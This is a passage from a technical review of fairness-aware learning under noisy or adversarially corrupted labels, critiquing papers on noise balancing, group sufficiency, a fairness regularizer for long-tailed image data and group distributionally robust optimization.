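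Liu and Wang compare each example with its two nearest neighbours to find out which class is noisier without using true labels. They assume that an example and its two neighbours share the same true label. They first resample the data so that half of the recorded labels are positive. If recorded positives then agree with both neighbours less often than recorded negatives do, true positives have the higher noise rate. In that case, the algorithm flips more and more of the recorded negatives until the two agreement rates match.

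They apply the same idea to groups, and prove that if the noise rates are equal across groups, equalized odds on the recorded labels implies equalized odds on the true ones. The proof resamples each group so that half of its recorded labels are positive, but resampling cannot change the error rates within the recorded classes. The conclusion also requires equal true base rates. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong in both groups, while half of A and a fifth of B are truly positive. For every 100 members of B, 16 of the 20 true positives are recorded as positive, and so are 16 of the 80 true negatives. A perfect classifier would accept 80% of A's recorded positives but only 50% of B's, which violates the constraint.

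Liu and Wang's 2021 results are mixed. In one test, they trained logistic regression under equalized odds with 20% of one group's labels wrong and 40% of the other's. Balancing the noise reduced the fairness violation from 6.5 to 3.2 points on Adult and from 5.9 to 1.4 on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, but increased it from 2.9 to 6.1 on COMPAS. In tests without a constraint, balancing usually improved accuracy on two-class problems. On ten-class image problems, it lowered the accuracy of ordinary training when the noise rates were far apart, for example from 85.2% to 81.9% on handwritten digits.

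### Scores that mean different things

Group sufficiency, under which a score means the same thing in every group, behaves differently under noise. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove that if a score is sufficient on the recorded labels and the noise rates are the same in every group, it is sufficient on the true labels too. Unlike equalized odds, this doesn't require equal base rates. For two classes, the true chance at a given score is

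(recorded chance − ρ-) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ-),

which depends on the group only through its noise rates.

If the rates of wrong labels differ between groups, a measure that is equal across groups on the recorded labels is generally unequal on the true labels. In the employer's case, where only group B has wrong labels, a score of 0.45 that is calibrated to the recorded labels in both groups means a 45% chance of being qualified in A but a 75% chance in B.

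Zhang and colleagues penalize the information that a person's group still gives about the true label once the score is known. They estimate this quantity from noisy labels by inverting each group's noise rates. On Adult, with ordinary cross-entropy loss, the penalty reduced the average sufficiency gap from 0.029 to 0.016. AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, barely changed (from 0.899 to 0.903).

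On a dataset of law students, the noisy-label method with the smallest gap, 0.050, had an AUROC of 0.257, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. These figures also come from favourable conditions, in which Zhang and colleagues knew the noise rates and chose their settings using clean validation labels. When they estimated the rates instead, the penalties still generally improved fairness, but the gains in performance were limited.

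### Corruption chosen by an adversary

All these corrections assume that errors occur at random within a group and class. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, drop that assumption. In their model, each training record has probability α of being marked, and an adversary may replace the marked records with anything. The adversary knows the population, the data and the training algorithm, while the learner sees only the corrupted dataset.

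Konstantinov and Lampert prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness for every population and every finite set of rules, even with unlimited data. This holds for demographic parity and equal opportunity, whether engineers enforce fairness before, during or after training. The unavoidable extra unfairness is inversely proportional to the share of the rarer group. An adversary can also make the learner choose a classifier that is as accurate as possible but very unfair, so testing overall accuracy would not expose the unfairness. Two natural algorithms achieve the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor.

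Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a simple bound that explains why small groups are so exposed. If a group makes up a share r of the population, corruption at rate α can change a fixed rule's measured acceptance rate in that group by at most

α / ((1 − α)r + α).

For example, suppose there are 10,000 records, of which 500 belong to group B, and α is 1%. The adversary can replace about 100 records, about five of them from B, with invented members of B whom the rule accepts. Group B then has about 495 genuine members and 100 invented ones. If the rule accepts none of the genuine members, it appears to accept 100 out of 595, or 17%. In a group of 5,000, the same 100 inventions would move the rate by only 2 percentage points.

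A change of this size can make the best fair rule look unfair. If the engineer must choose from a fixed set of rules, and the only other fair rule rejects everybody, accuracy drops sharply. Blum and colleagues avoid this by allowing randomized classifiers, which follow a rule most of the time and otherwise give a random answer. Their classifiers may also use the person's group.

Suppose the best fair rule accepts half of each group, and the adversary's invented records raise B's measured acceptance rate to 58.4%. The engineer can restore demographic parity on the records by rejecting a random 14% of the people in B whom the rule would accept. That changes about 36 decisions in a population of 10,000, so it lowers accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. In general, a smaller group allows a larger distortion, but correcting it affects fewer people. The two effects cancel, so the total loss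 is at most 2α/(1 − α) whatever the group sizes. ERM without a constraint also loses accuracy of order α in the worst case.

This answers Konstantinov and Lampert on accuracy but not on unfairness, because Blum and colleagues require equality only on the corrupted records. In the example, the classifier's true acceptance rate is 50% in A but about 43% in B, whose real members lose places because of records the adversary invented.

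For other constraints, the worst case can be much more costly.

| Constraint | Accuracy loss at corruption rate α |
|---|---|
| None | Order α |
| Demographic parity | Order α |
| Calibration within each group | Order α |
| Equal opportunity | Order √α |
| Equalized odds | Constant |
| Equal precision (the share of accepted people who are truly positive) | Constant |
| Minimax error | Constant |

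"Constant" means that the loss doesn't shrink to zero as α does, provided the smaller group shrinks with it.

The worst case for equal opportunity is a group whose share of the population is about √α. With 1% corruption, that is 1,000 people out of 10,000. Suppose half of each group is positive and a perfect classifier exists. The adversary adds 100 records that look exactly like B's negatives but have positive labels. The perfect classifier then appears to accept 495 of B's 595 positives, or 83%, compared with 100% in A. Even with random adjustments, raising B's rate to 100% requires accepting all of B's negatives, which adds 500 mistakes. Lowering A's rate to match B's requires rejecting 17% of A's positives, which adds about 757. At best, 1% corruption lowers accuracy by 5 points. The loss would be smaller if B were much smaller, because it would have fewer negatives to accept, or much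 larger, because the false records would change its acceptance rate less.

For equalized odds, Blum and colleagues consider a group whose share of the data is no larger than the corruption rate. The adversary adds a copy of each member with the opposite label, so no classifier can distinguish positives from negatives in that group's records. The constraint then forbids distinguishing them in the other group as well. If half of the other group is positive, the error there is 50%.

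The damage is serious even when the group is several times larger. If B has 500 of the 10,000 people, the adversary can add 50 positives with negative labels and 50 negatives with positive labels. A classifier that is perfect on B then appears to accept 83% of its positives and 17% of its negatives. Equalized odds then forces an error of about 17% on A, which makes up 95% of the population and has correct labels.

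The minimax objective, which minimizes the worst-off group's error, fails for a simpler reason. An adversary who can overwrite as many records as a group has members can make that group's data useless, and that group's error then determines the value of the objective. Blum and colleagues treat this case only informally. The small group loses accuracy, but overall accuracy need not fall much.

None of these constraints improves on ERM's worst-case guarantee. This is consistent with Blum and Stangl's earlier recovery theorem, because the errors in that theorem left the true positive rate undistorted even when they were very common. Here, an adversary aims a few errors at whatever the constraint measures. Blum and colleagues suggest studying an adversary of intermediate strength, whose errors might be closer to the mistakes people make when collecting data.

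Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that fair machine learning needs strict data collection. Their bound suggests starting with the records that appear to belong to the smaller group. In the demographic parity example, all 100 invented records are among the 595 that appear to belong to group B. Checking those 595 would find all 100, while checking 595 records chosen at random from the whole dataset would find about six.

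## Experiments with a fairness penalty on noisy, long-tailed images

Image collections often have both small sub-populations and wrong labels. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data*, tested whether a fairness penalty helps a neural network learn from data with both problems. They added the penalty to six existing training methods and measured accuracy on clean labels. With the ordinary loss and the images divided into two groups, the penalty raised accuracy in all 24 settings across two standard image collections. A revised version, *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer* (2026), was published at the AAAI conference and has the same main results but a weaker theoretical claim.

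### What small sub-populations contribute

Wei and colleagues first deleted small sub-populations to see what difference they make. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They gave 20% of the training images a wrong label, then removed images from some classes to create a long tail. To find sub-populations, they used a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, and grouped similar lists into 100 clusters. Seventeen clusters had fewer than 50 training images.

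They then deleted one of these small clusters, retrained the network, and recorded how its accuracy changed on each of the 100 clusters in the test data. The changes varied more with noisy training labels than with clean ones. With noisy labels, deleting certain small clusters also changed the network's confidence in the right answer for more of the individual test images.

With clean labels, deleting one of five clusters that each had more than 500 images changed overall accuracy by between −4.1 and +0.3 percentage points, depending on the cluster. With noisy labels, two of the five still clearly helped the network, but another became harmful.

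The wider spread is weak evidence that small clusters matter more under noise, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points also differ, and noisy labels may well increase that difference. Wei and colleagues could have checked for this by retraining without deleting anything, or by deleting the same number of random images, but their plots show neither comparison.

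They also looked at how existing remedies affect different sub-populations. The six training methods in the paper differ in their loss:

- *Cross-entropy*, the ordinary loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label.
- *Label smoothing* trains the network towards a softer target, such as 90% for the recorded label with the rest spread over the other classes.
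- *Negative label smoothing* moves the target in the opposite direction.
- *Peer loss* subtracts the loss on randomly mismatched images and labels, so the network gains nothing by merely following how common each label is.
- *Focal loss* gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure.
- *Logit adjustment* corrects the network's scores for how common each class is.

The comparison used CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. On long-tailed data with wrong labels, label smoothing reduced accuracy to almost zero on sub-populations where cross-entropy scored below 50%, and raised it on the others. Peer loss tended to do the opposite, lowering accuracy where cross-entropy scored above 50%. A remedy can therefore raise average accuracy while sharply lowering it for some sub-populations. Wei and colleagues designed their penalty to discourage this.

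### How the penalty works

The penalty, which they call the fairness regularizer, compares how well the network fits the recorded labels in different groups. A group's fit is the average probability that the network gives to the recorded labels of its images. Training minimizes

average loss + λ × the sum over groups of |group's fit − overall fit|.

Wei and colleagues would have preferred to compare accuracies, but they used probabilities because standard training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and accuracy changes in jumps. They calculated the penalty, a soft version of risk parity, on each batch of 128 images, using labels that may be wrong.

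They did not enforce equality strictly, for two reasons. A network can satisfy a strict constraint by levelling down, and the usual way of enforcing one, which raises λ for whichever group violates it, would probably give the worst group a very large weight and harm overall accuracy. They therefore kept λ fixed during training and used the same value for every group.

The penalty also requires dividing the images into groups. Wei and colleagues did this in two ways, neither of which uses the recorded classes, since some of those labels are wrong. One clusters similar images, with as many clusters as classes. The other uses the output of a network trained on ImageNet to divide the images into two groups, one about five times as large as the other.

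With two groups, the two differences in the formula add up to the gap in fit between the groups. Suppose the larger group, with five sixths of the images, has the better fit, and the network gives probability p to the recorded label of one of its images. A small increase in p lowers the cross-entropy in proportion to 1/p but raises the penalty in proportion to 1.2λ. The two effects balance at p = 1/(1.2λ), which is 83% when λ is 1 and 42% when λ is 2. Above that point, giving the recorded label less probability reduces the total loss.

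For an image in the smaller group, raising p lowers both the loss and the penalty, at a combined rate proportional to 1/p + 6λ. If p is ½ and λ is 1, the incentive to fit the label is four times as strong as it would be without the penalty.

As long as the network fits the larger group better, the penalty gives extra weight to the smaller group and stops the network from agreeing too confidently with the larger group's labels. Reweighting also gives the smaller group extra weight, and many methods for noisy labels limit overconfidence in a similar way. Either effect could raise accuracy even if equality between groups had no value in itself.

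### Results on CIFAR

Wei and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They set the imbalance, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, to 10, 50 or 100. At 100, the classes in CIFAR-10 range from 5,000 training images down to 50, and those in CIFAR-100 from 500 down to 5. Either 20% or 50% of the labels were wrong. A wrong label was either equally likely to be any other class (symmetric noise) or more likely to be a common class (imbalance noise).

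The table shows test accuracy with cross-entropy, alone and with each version of the penalty, in some of the settings.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Imbalance | No penalty | Penalty, clusters | Penalty, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, symmetric | 10 | 80.70 | 81.19 | 81.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, symmetric | 100 | 61.80 | 63.97 | 65.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50%, symmetric | 100 | 36.44 | 45.63 | 46.33 |
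| CIFAR-10 | 50%, imbalance | 100 | 37.44 | 39.97 | 39.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, symmetric | 100 | 26.98 | 27.19 | 30.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50%, symmetric | 100 | 4.76 | 15.39 | 19.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50%, imbalance | 100 | 13.87 | 15.19 | 15.93 |

The two largest of the 24 gains for cross-entropy with two groups were 9.9 and 14.3 points, both under 50% symmetric noise. The median gain was about 2.2 points.

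Across all six losses, the two-group penalty raised accuracy in 123 of 144 comparisons, and the cluster version did so in 100. Some of the exceptions were large. The two-group penalty lowered accuracy from 27.32% to 21.93% with logit adjustment on CIFAR-10, at 50% symmetric noise and an imbalance of 100. It also lowered accuracy from 65.69% to 62.43% with label smoothing, at 20% symmetric noise and the same imbalance.

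Wei and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of each class for CIFAR-10 at 50% noise and an imbalance of 50. The penalty mostly helped the classes on which the network had done worst, which are usually the rare ones. A fairness method should do this, but any method that gives rare classes more weight would probably produce the same plot.

### Results with real labelling mistakes

Artificial noise is random within each class, while people tend to mislabel images that are hard to recognize. The preprint therefore includes tests on versions of CIFAR that people had relabelled, and on Animal-10N, which contains five pairs of easily confused animals. The two-group penalty raised accuracy in 17 of 18 settings with cross-entropy, with a median gain of about 1.4 points, and in 14 of 18 with logit adjustment.

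The gains were usually larger when more labels were wrong. CIFAR-10 has three sets of human labels, in which 9%, 18% and 40% of the labels are wrong. At an imbalance of 10, the penalty raised the accuracy of classifiers trained with cross-entropy by 0.1, 0.3 and 2.8 points respectively. But at an imbalance of 100, the gain was slightly smaller with 40% wrong labels than with 18%.

One of these tests measured accuracy on sub-populations that neither the training labels nor the penalty's two groups identified. The network learned to sort photographs into 20 broad classes, such as aquatic mammals, and Wei and colleagues averaged its accuracy over 100 narrower classes, such as beavers and dolphins. With the penalty, this average rose by 1.1 or 1.2 points at every level of imbalance. The gain is modest but more relevant to fairness than most of the others, because it concerns hidden groups within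 a class.

On Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, the penalty made almost no difference. At the default weight of 1, accuracy rose from 72.68% to 72.99% with cross-entropy and by 0.03 to 0.24 points with the other five losses. The choice of weight had a larger effect. Across the seven weights above zero, accuracy with cross-entropy ranged from 72.44% to 73.10%, with no clear trend, and weights of 0.1 and 2 both gave lower accuracy than no penalty.

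### Weaknesses in the evidence

The CIFAR figures come from the best epoch, the pass through the training data after which the network did best on the test set. An engineer without clean test labels couldn't make that choice. It can affect the score a lot, because networks often learn general patterns first and memorize wrong labels later. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Logit Adjustment for Learning with Long-Tailed Noisy Data*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with 50% imbalance noise and an imbalance of 100, which scored 39.70% at its best epoch but averaged 28.79% over the last ten.

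That 11-point difference is larger than any gain from the penalty with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. The penalty might look better or worse at the last epoch, depending on whether it slows memorization. Wei and colleagues report both figures only for Clothing1M, where the gain for cross-entropy is about the same in both.

They also had more freedom to tune the penalty than to tune the baselines. They tried several values of λ for the cluster version, and for both versions they chose different values for different losses and datasets. They describe no separate validation data for these choices.

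The classes differed greatly in size in the training set but were equally large in the test set. At an imbalance of 100, the rarest class in CIFAR-10 makes up 0.4% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Any method that puts more emphasis on rare classes is therefore likely to raise test accuracy. Weighting every class equally is a reasonable goal, but it means that the target proportions are known in advance, so reweighting is the natural method to compare against, as it was for Maity and colleagues' method.

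In Wei and colleagues' table, cross-entropy without the penalty scored only 4.76% on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise and an imbalance of 100. *Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 15.51% for cross-entropy at the same imbalance with 60% symmetric noise, although with a different network and training schedule. Wei and colleagues also got 19.39% from label smoothing without the penalty, slightly more than from cross-entropy with it. The penalty's apparent gain of 14 points over cross-entropy alone therefore probably owes much to a training run that went wrong.

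Without that setting, the average gain for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 falls from 3.3 to 2.3 points with two groups, and from 1.3 to 0.4 with clusters. The preprint's Animal-10N results include an even more extreme case, in which logit adjustment's accuracy rose from 13.06%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, to 48.30%.

Logit adjustment also did surprisingly badly under symmetric noise. Without the penalty, it beat cross-entropy in all 12 settings with imbalance noise but did worse in 10 of the 12 with symmetric noise. Wei and colleagues may have used the wrong class frequencies. Logit adjustment in effect divides each class's probability by that class's frequency. At 50% symmetric noise and an imbalance of 100 on CIFAR-10, the most common class makes up 40.3% of the true labels but 23.5% of the recorded ones, while the rarest class's share rises from 0.4% to 5.7% because many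 images from other classes are wrongly given its label.

An image from the most common class has a 50% chance of being recorded correctly and a 5.6% chance of being recorded as the rarest class. Dividing these probabilities by the recorded class frequencies gives scores of 2.1 and 1.0, so the network would choose the correct class. Dividing by the true frequencies gives 1.2 and 13.8, so it would choose the rarest class. Under imbalance noise the two sets of frequencies are similar, so mistakenly using the true ones would do little harm. The paper doesn't state which frequencies it used, but using the true ones would explain why the method failed under one kind of noise and not the other.

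The preprint reports a paired t-test for each loss and dataset. Each test compares 12 pairs of accuracies, one for every combination of noise type, noise rate and imbalance. Wei and colleagues counted a result as significant if p was below 0.1. By that standard, the two-group penalty significantly improved accuracy in 11 of 12 tests, and the cluster version did so in 4 of 12. At the more usual level of 0.05, the counts fall to 8 and 3.

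The tests treat 12 different settings as repeated measurements of one effect. But the settings share the same photographs and test set, and the effect clearly varies with the noise and the imbalance. Repeating each setting from several random starting points would have shown whether the gain in that setting was larger than chance variation.

One of the significant results also contradicts the paper's table of accuracies. For logit adjustment on CIFAR-100, the table shows the two-group penalty lowering accuracy by an average of 0.24 points, but the paper reports a significant improvement from the test. The reported statistics match the table almost exactly if the results of the two versions under imbalance noise are swapped, so one of the tables is probably mislabelled. Correcting this would change the count of 123 to 125 and the count of 100 to 98. The accuracy table also has two cross-entropy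 scores on CIFAR-100, 46.02% and 26.98%, that are identical under both kinds of noise. This is unlikely when the training labels differ, and may be another copying error.

Wei and colleagues still included the t-tests in the manuscript they submitted to AAAI, but left them and the results on human labels out of the published paper. They acknowledge that they tested the method only on image classification.

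**Two groups worked better than many.** If the penalty helped by treating real sub-populations equally, many groups should work at least as well as two. Wei and colleagues attribute the result to small samples. On CIFAR-100, a batch of 128 images contains on average only 1.28 images from each of the 100 clusters, so each cluster's measured fit is mostly chance. The penalty then pushes individual images towards the average fit, largely regardless of their group.

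The explanation is convincing for CIFAR-100 but less so for CIFAR-10, where an average cluster has about 13 images in each batch. With cross-entropy, the two-group version still did better in 8 of the 12 CIFAR-10 settings. It is also unclear what the two groups represent, because Wei and colleagues call them head and tail but report only the ratio of their sizes, not which classes each contains.

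### Would something simpler work as well?

Three further experiments would help to isolate the effect of fairness:

- *Random groups.* Applying the penalty to random groups of the same sizes would keep the formula but remove any connection with real sub-populations. If accuracy still rose, equal treatment of sub-populations could not be the reason.
- *Plain reweighting.* Giving the smaller group a fixed extra weight, without comparing its fit with the larger group's, would show whether the weight alone is enough.
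- *A limit on confidence.* Discouraging very confident predictions for all images alike would test the penalty's other side effect.

Wei and colleagues ran none of these. Their closest substitute for plain reweighting is logit adjustment, which also corrects for class sizes. Under imbalance noise, where logit adjustment worked properly, using it without the penalty was more accurate than using cross-entropy with the two-group penalty in 8 of 12 settings.

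Hong and colleagues tested the fairness penalty independently, as one of the baselines for their own, different method. In 16 settings with artificial noise, the penalty beat cross-entropy in 10. Plain logit adjustment beat cross-entropy in 15 and the fairness penalty in all 16. The table gives some of their results, including two with real labelling mistakes. Under asymmetric noise, wrong labels are spread unevenly over the other classes.

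| Data | Imbalance | Cross-entropy | Fairness penalty | Logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 100 | 28.04 | 30.15 | 42.64 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric noise | 10 | 23.63 | 16.99 | 24.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric noise | 10 | 62.88 | 69.13 | 76.17 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 100 | 17.89 | 20.46 | 27.58 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels | 100 | 49.86 | 49.02 | 60.69 |
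| Clothing1M | 10 | 46.41 | 47.04 | 53.28 |

The penalty beat cross-entropy in 7 of 8 settings with asymmetric noise, but in only 3 of 8 with symmetric noise, where Wei and colleagues had found their largest gains. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, and Hong and colleagues had less reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. Still, their results suggest that the benefit is fragile and that correcting for class frequencies usually helps more.

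Methods that repair the labels have reached much higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 with 50% imbalance noise and an imbalance of 100, the same noise and imbalance as in one of Wei and colleagues' settings. Their method replaces doubtful labels with a mixture of the recorded label and the network's own prediction, then applies logit adjustment using the class frequencies of the repaired labels. It reached 86.71%. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, cross-entropy scored 37.44% in this setting, and the best result with any loss and either version of the penalty was 42.93%. Part of the difference comes from other choices, such as stronger image augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images.

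Chen and colleagues also show that correcting for class sizes can be difficult when labels are noisy. The accuracy of their method fell from 86.71% to 44.30% when they fixed the class frequencies at those of the recorded labels instead of updating them during training. This drop is hard to reconcile with the 78.74% they report for plain logit adjustment in the same setting. Still, the drop suggests a possible use for the fairness penalty, which needs no estimate of class frequencies.

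### The theory behind the penalty

The preprint claims more than the experiments show, stating that minimizing the risk on noisy, long-tailed data under the fairness constraint "returns the Bayes optimal classifier". The AAAI paper claims only to give insight into how the penalty reduces the bias that noisy labels cause. The weaker wording is justified because the preprint's proof contains an error and concerns a different constraint from the one used in the experiments.

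The proof uses an artificial population with one feature and two equally common classes. The feature is normally distributed in each class, with the same spread but a different average, so the best rule is a cut-off halfway between the two averages. Each class has a head and a tail, but "tail" here means the cases closest to the other class, not a rare class. The share of wrong labels may differ between classes and between head and tail.

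Wrong labels can move the cut-off in this model. Suppose the true averages are 5 for positives and −5 for negatives, so the best cut-off is 0. If 30% of the recorded positives and 10% of the recorded negatives are mislabelled, the recorded averages are 2 and −4. An engineer who puts the cut-off halfway between them would choose −1.

To show that fairness corrects this, Wei and colleagues first express the error on recorded labels in terms of the error on true labels. This step, Lemma A.5, has four lines, for recorded positives and recorded negatives in the head and in the tail. The lines for recorded positives are correct, as shares of all cases in the head or tail. The lines for recorded negatives are not. With half the population positive, the lemma gives the error on recorded negatives as

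½ρ+ × Err+ + ½(1 − ρ-) × (1 − Err-),

where ρ+ and ρ- are again the rates of wrong labels, and Err+ and Err- the true error rates. A classifier disagrees with a negative label when it predicts positive. It does so for the true positives it gets right and the true negatives it gets wrong, so the formula should be

½ρ+ × (1 − Err+) + ½(1 − ρ-) × Err-.

The lemma's formula gives the share of cases in which the classifier agrees with the negative label. For a perfect classifier and perfect labels, the correct formula gives an error of zero, but the lemma's gives ½, as if the classifier were wrong about every negative.

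The mistake leaves the theorem that follows without a valid proof. Adding the lemma's lines for recorded positives and recorded negatives gives ½(Err+ + 1 − Err-), which is lowest when the classifier accepts everyone. The proof instead treats the sum as proportional to Err+ + Err-, the quantity required for the theorem.

The conclusion still does not follow after the formulas are corrected. The theorem requires the two classes to have equal error rates on the *recorded* labels, but the earlier derivation of the error on noisy labels showed that equal *true* error rates remove the bias. When the classes have different rates of wrong labels, the theorem's requirement can rule out even a perfect classifier.

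The penalty in the experiments also differs from the theorem's condition, which requires equal error rates for positives and negatives within the head, and again within the tail. The penalty compares each group's average fit with the overall average and ignores differences between classes within a group. If a classifier misclassified 35% of positives and 5% of negatives in both the head and the tail, a penalty on the groups' accuracies would be zero, even though the theorem's condition fails badly. The cluster version of the penalty may come closer to comparing classes if its clusters resemble the true classes, but it was the less successful of the two versions.

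Finally, the theorem cannot explain the gains on CIFAR with artificial noise. The bias it describes is proportional to the difference between the classes' rates of wrong labels. Both kinds of artificial noise mislabel the same share of every class, so under the theorem there is no bias for the penalty to remove, but accuracy still rose in most of these settings. The gains more likely come from the extra weight on the smaller group and the limit on confidence, which can both help when all classes are equally noisy.

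## Experiments with training for the worst-off group

Wei and colleagues' penalty probably raised accuracy by giving the smaller group extra weight. Engineers can do this more directly, without aiming for equality, by training the model to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Researchers call this minimax fairness.

Training for the worst-off group is also a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) define DRO in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* as the search for decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a family of distributions consistent with what is known. In group DRO, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the training groups, while the data within each group stay the same.

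As with risk profiles, the overall loss is an average of the groups' losses, weighted by each group's share of the target population. It can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when everyone belongs to the worst-off group. Minimizing the worst group's loss is therefore the same as minimizing the overall loss under the least favourable mix of groups.

### How the objective differs from risk parity

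In the earlier example, both groups could reach a loss of 0.18, so risk parity and group DRO chose the same classifier. They choose differently when one group's cases are harder to predict with any classifier. The table covers that case again and adds a classifier that levels ERM down. The last column is for a population in which the majority makes up 80%.

| Classifier | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Gap | Overall loss |
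|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Group DRO | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Risk parity | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Levelled down | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Strict risk parity rules out the group DRO classifier, even though that classifier is better for both groups than the one parity selects. Adding a penalty of λ times the risk gap between the groups does less harm if λ is moderate. The penalty selects the same classifier as group DRO when λ is between 0.3 and 1, and selects parity when λ is above 1. But once λ exceeds 0.8, the levelled-down classifier scores better than ERM on the penalized objective, even though the minority gains nothing and the majority's loss triples.

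This change doesn't affect the group DRO objective, which counts only the highest group loss, and that is 0.30 in both cases. An engineer would need to break such ties by average loss.

Guarding against the worst mix of groups can also reduce accuracy on likely mixes. In the table, ERM has a lower overall loss than group DRO whenever the minority makes up less than half of the target population.

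### Training without group labels

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied online services that don't know which group a user belongs to. Users who get poor results tend to leave, so a badly served minority supplies less data and the next model performs even worse for it. In a simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, but chance fluctuations were enough to start this cycle. In most runs with repeated ERM, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

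Hashimoto and colleagues' method needs only a lower limit, α, on the smallest group's share of the users. Testing a model only on that group would multiply each member's weight by at most 1/α, so the group lies within a known distance of the whole population. The method minimizes the worst loss over all distributions within that distance. They set the distance, a chi-squared divergence, at (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a group of 20%. A distance of 1/α − 1, or 4, would be enough, so their bound is more pessimistic than necessary.

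In practice, training uses high loss in place of a group label. It ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold η and minimizes the average of (loss − η)² over the rest.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on software that suggests the next word as people type. The training data were 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American and Standard-American English. A thousand paid participants retyped tweets in one dialect or the other, rated the system from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The team used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85, and slightly lowered both for the majority. The language models were very simple even for 2018, since they predicted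 each word from the previous one alone.

Hashimoto and colleagues warned against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the group that has suffered discrimination.

### Large networks need strong regularization

If group labels are available, training can target the worst group itself. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave each group a weight, raised the weights of groups with high loss after each step, and updated the network on the weighted loss. They used three datasets in which a misleading clue usually matches the label:

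- *Waterbirds* contains 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 show waterbirds on land.
- *CelebA* contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- *MultiNLI* contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a clue to contradiction, and only 1,521 pairs have such a word and a second sentence that follows from the first.

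A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. Its training loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. But the network may still fail on new members of a small group. Sagawa and colleagues prevented perfect fitting by either penalizing large weights at 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength or stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

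| Dataset | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues' figures show that, under standard regularization, group DRO brought a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds, almost none on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. Their conclusion that it brings no improvement in this setting therefore doesn't hold for Waterbirds. The strong penalty made ERM worse for the smallest groups, because when a network can't fit every example, ERM leaves the rare ones poorly fitted.

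Small groups also have a larger difference between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, performance improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

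In a broader search over settings, they compared group DRO with ERM and with reweighting that gives every group the same total weight. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

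Compared with ERM, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. On MultiNLI, reweighting lowered both accuracies.

Sagawa and colleagues also asked whether some fixed set of weights could always replace group DRO. They proved that it can when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which it isn't for neural networks. In their counterexample, group DRO finds a model with a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1. This can happen when two specialized models each do perfectly on one group and fail on the other, because any weighting then favours one of them over a balanced model. (Using each specialized model for a random half of the cases would give both groups a loss of 0.5, so the counterexample applies only to single models.)

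### Does simple rebalancing do as well?

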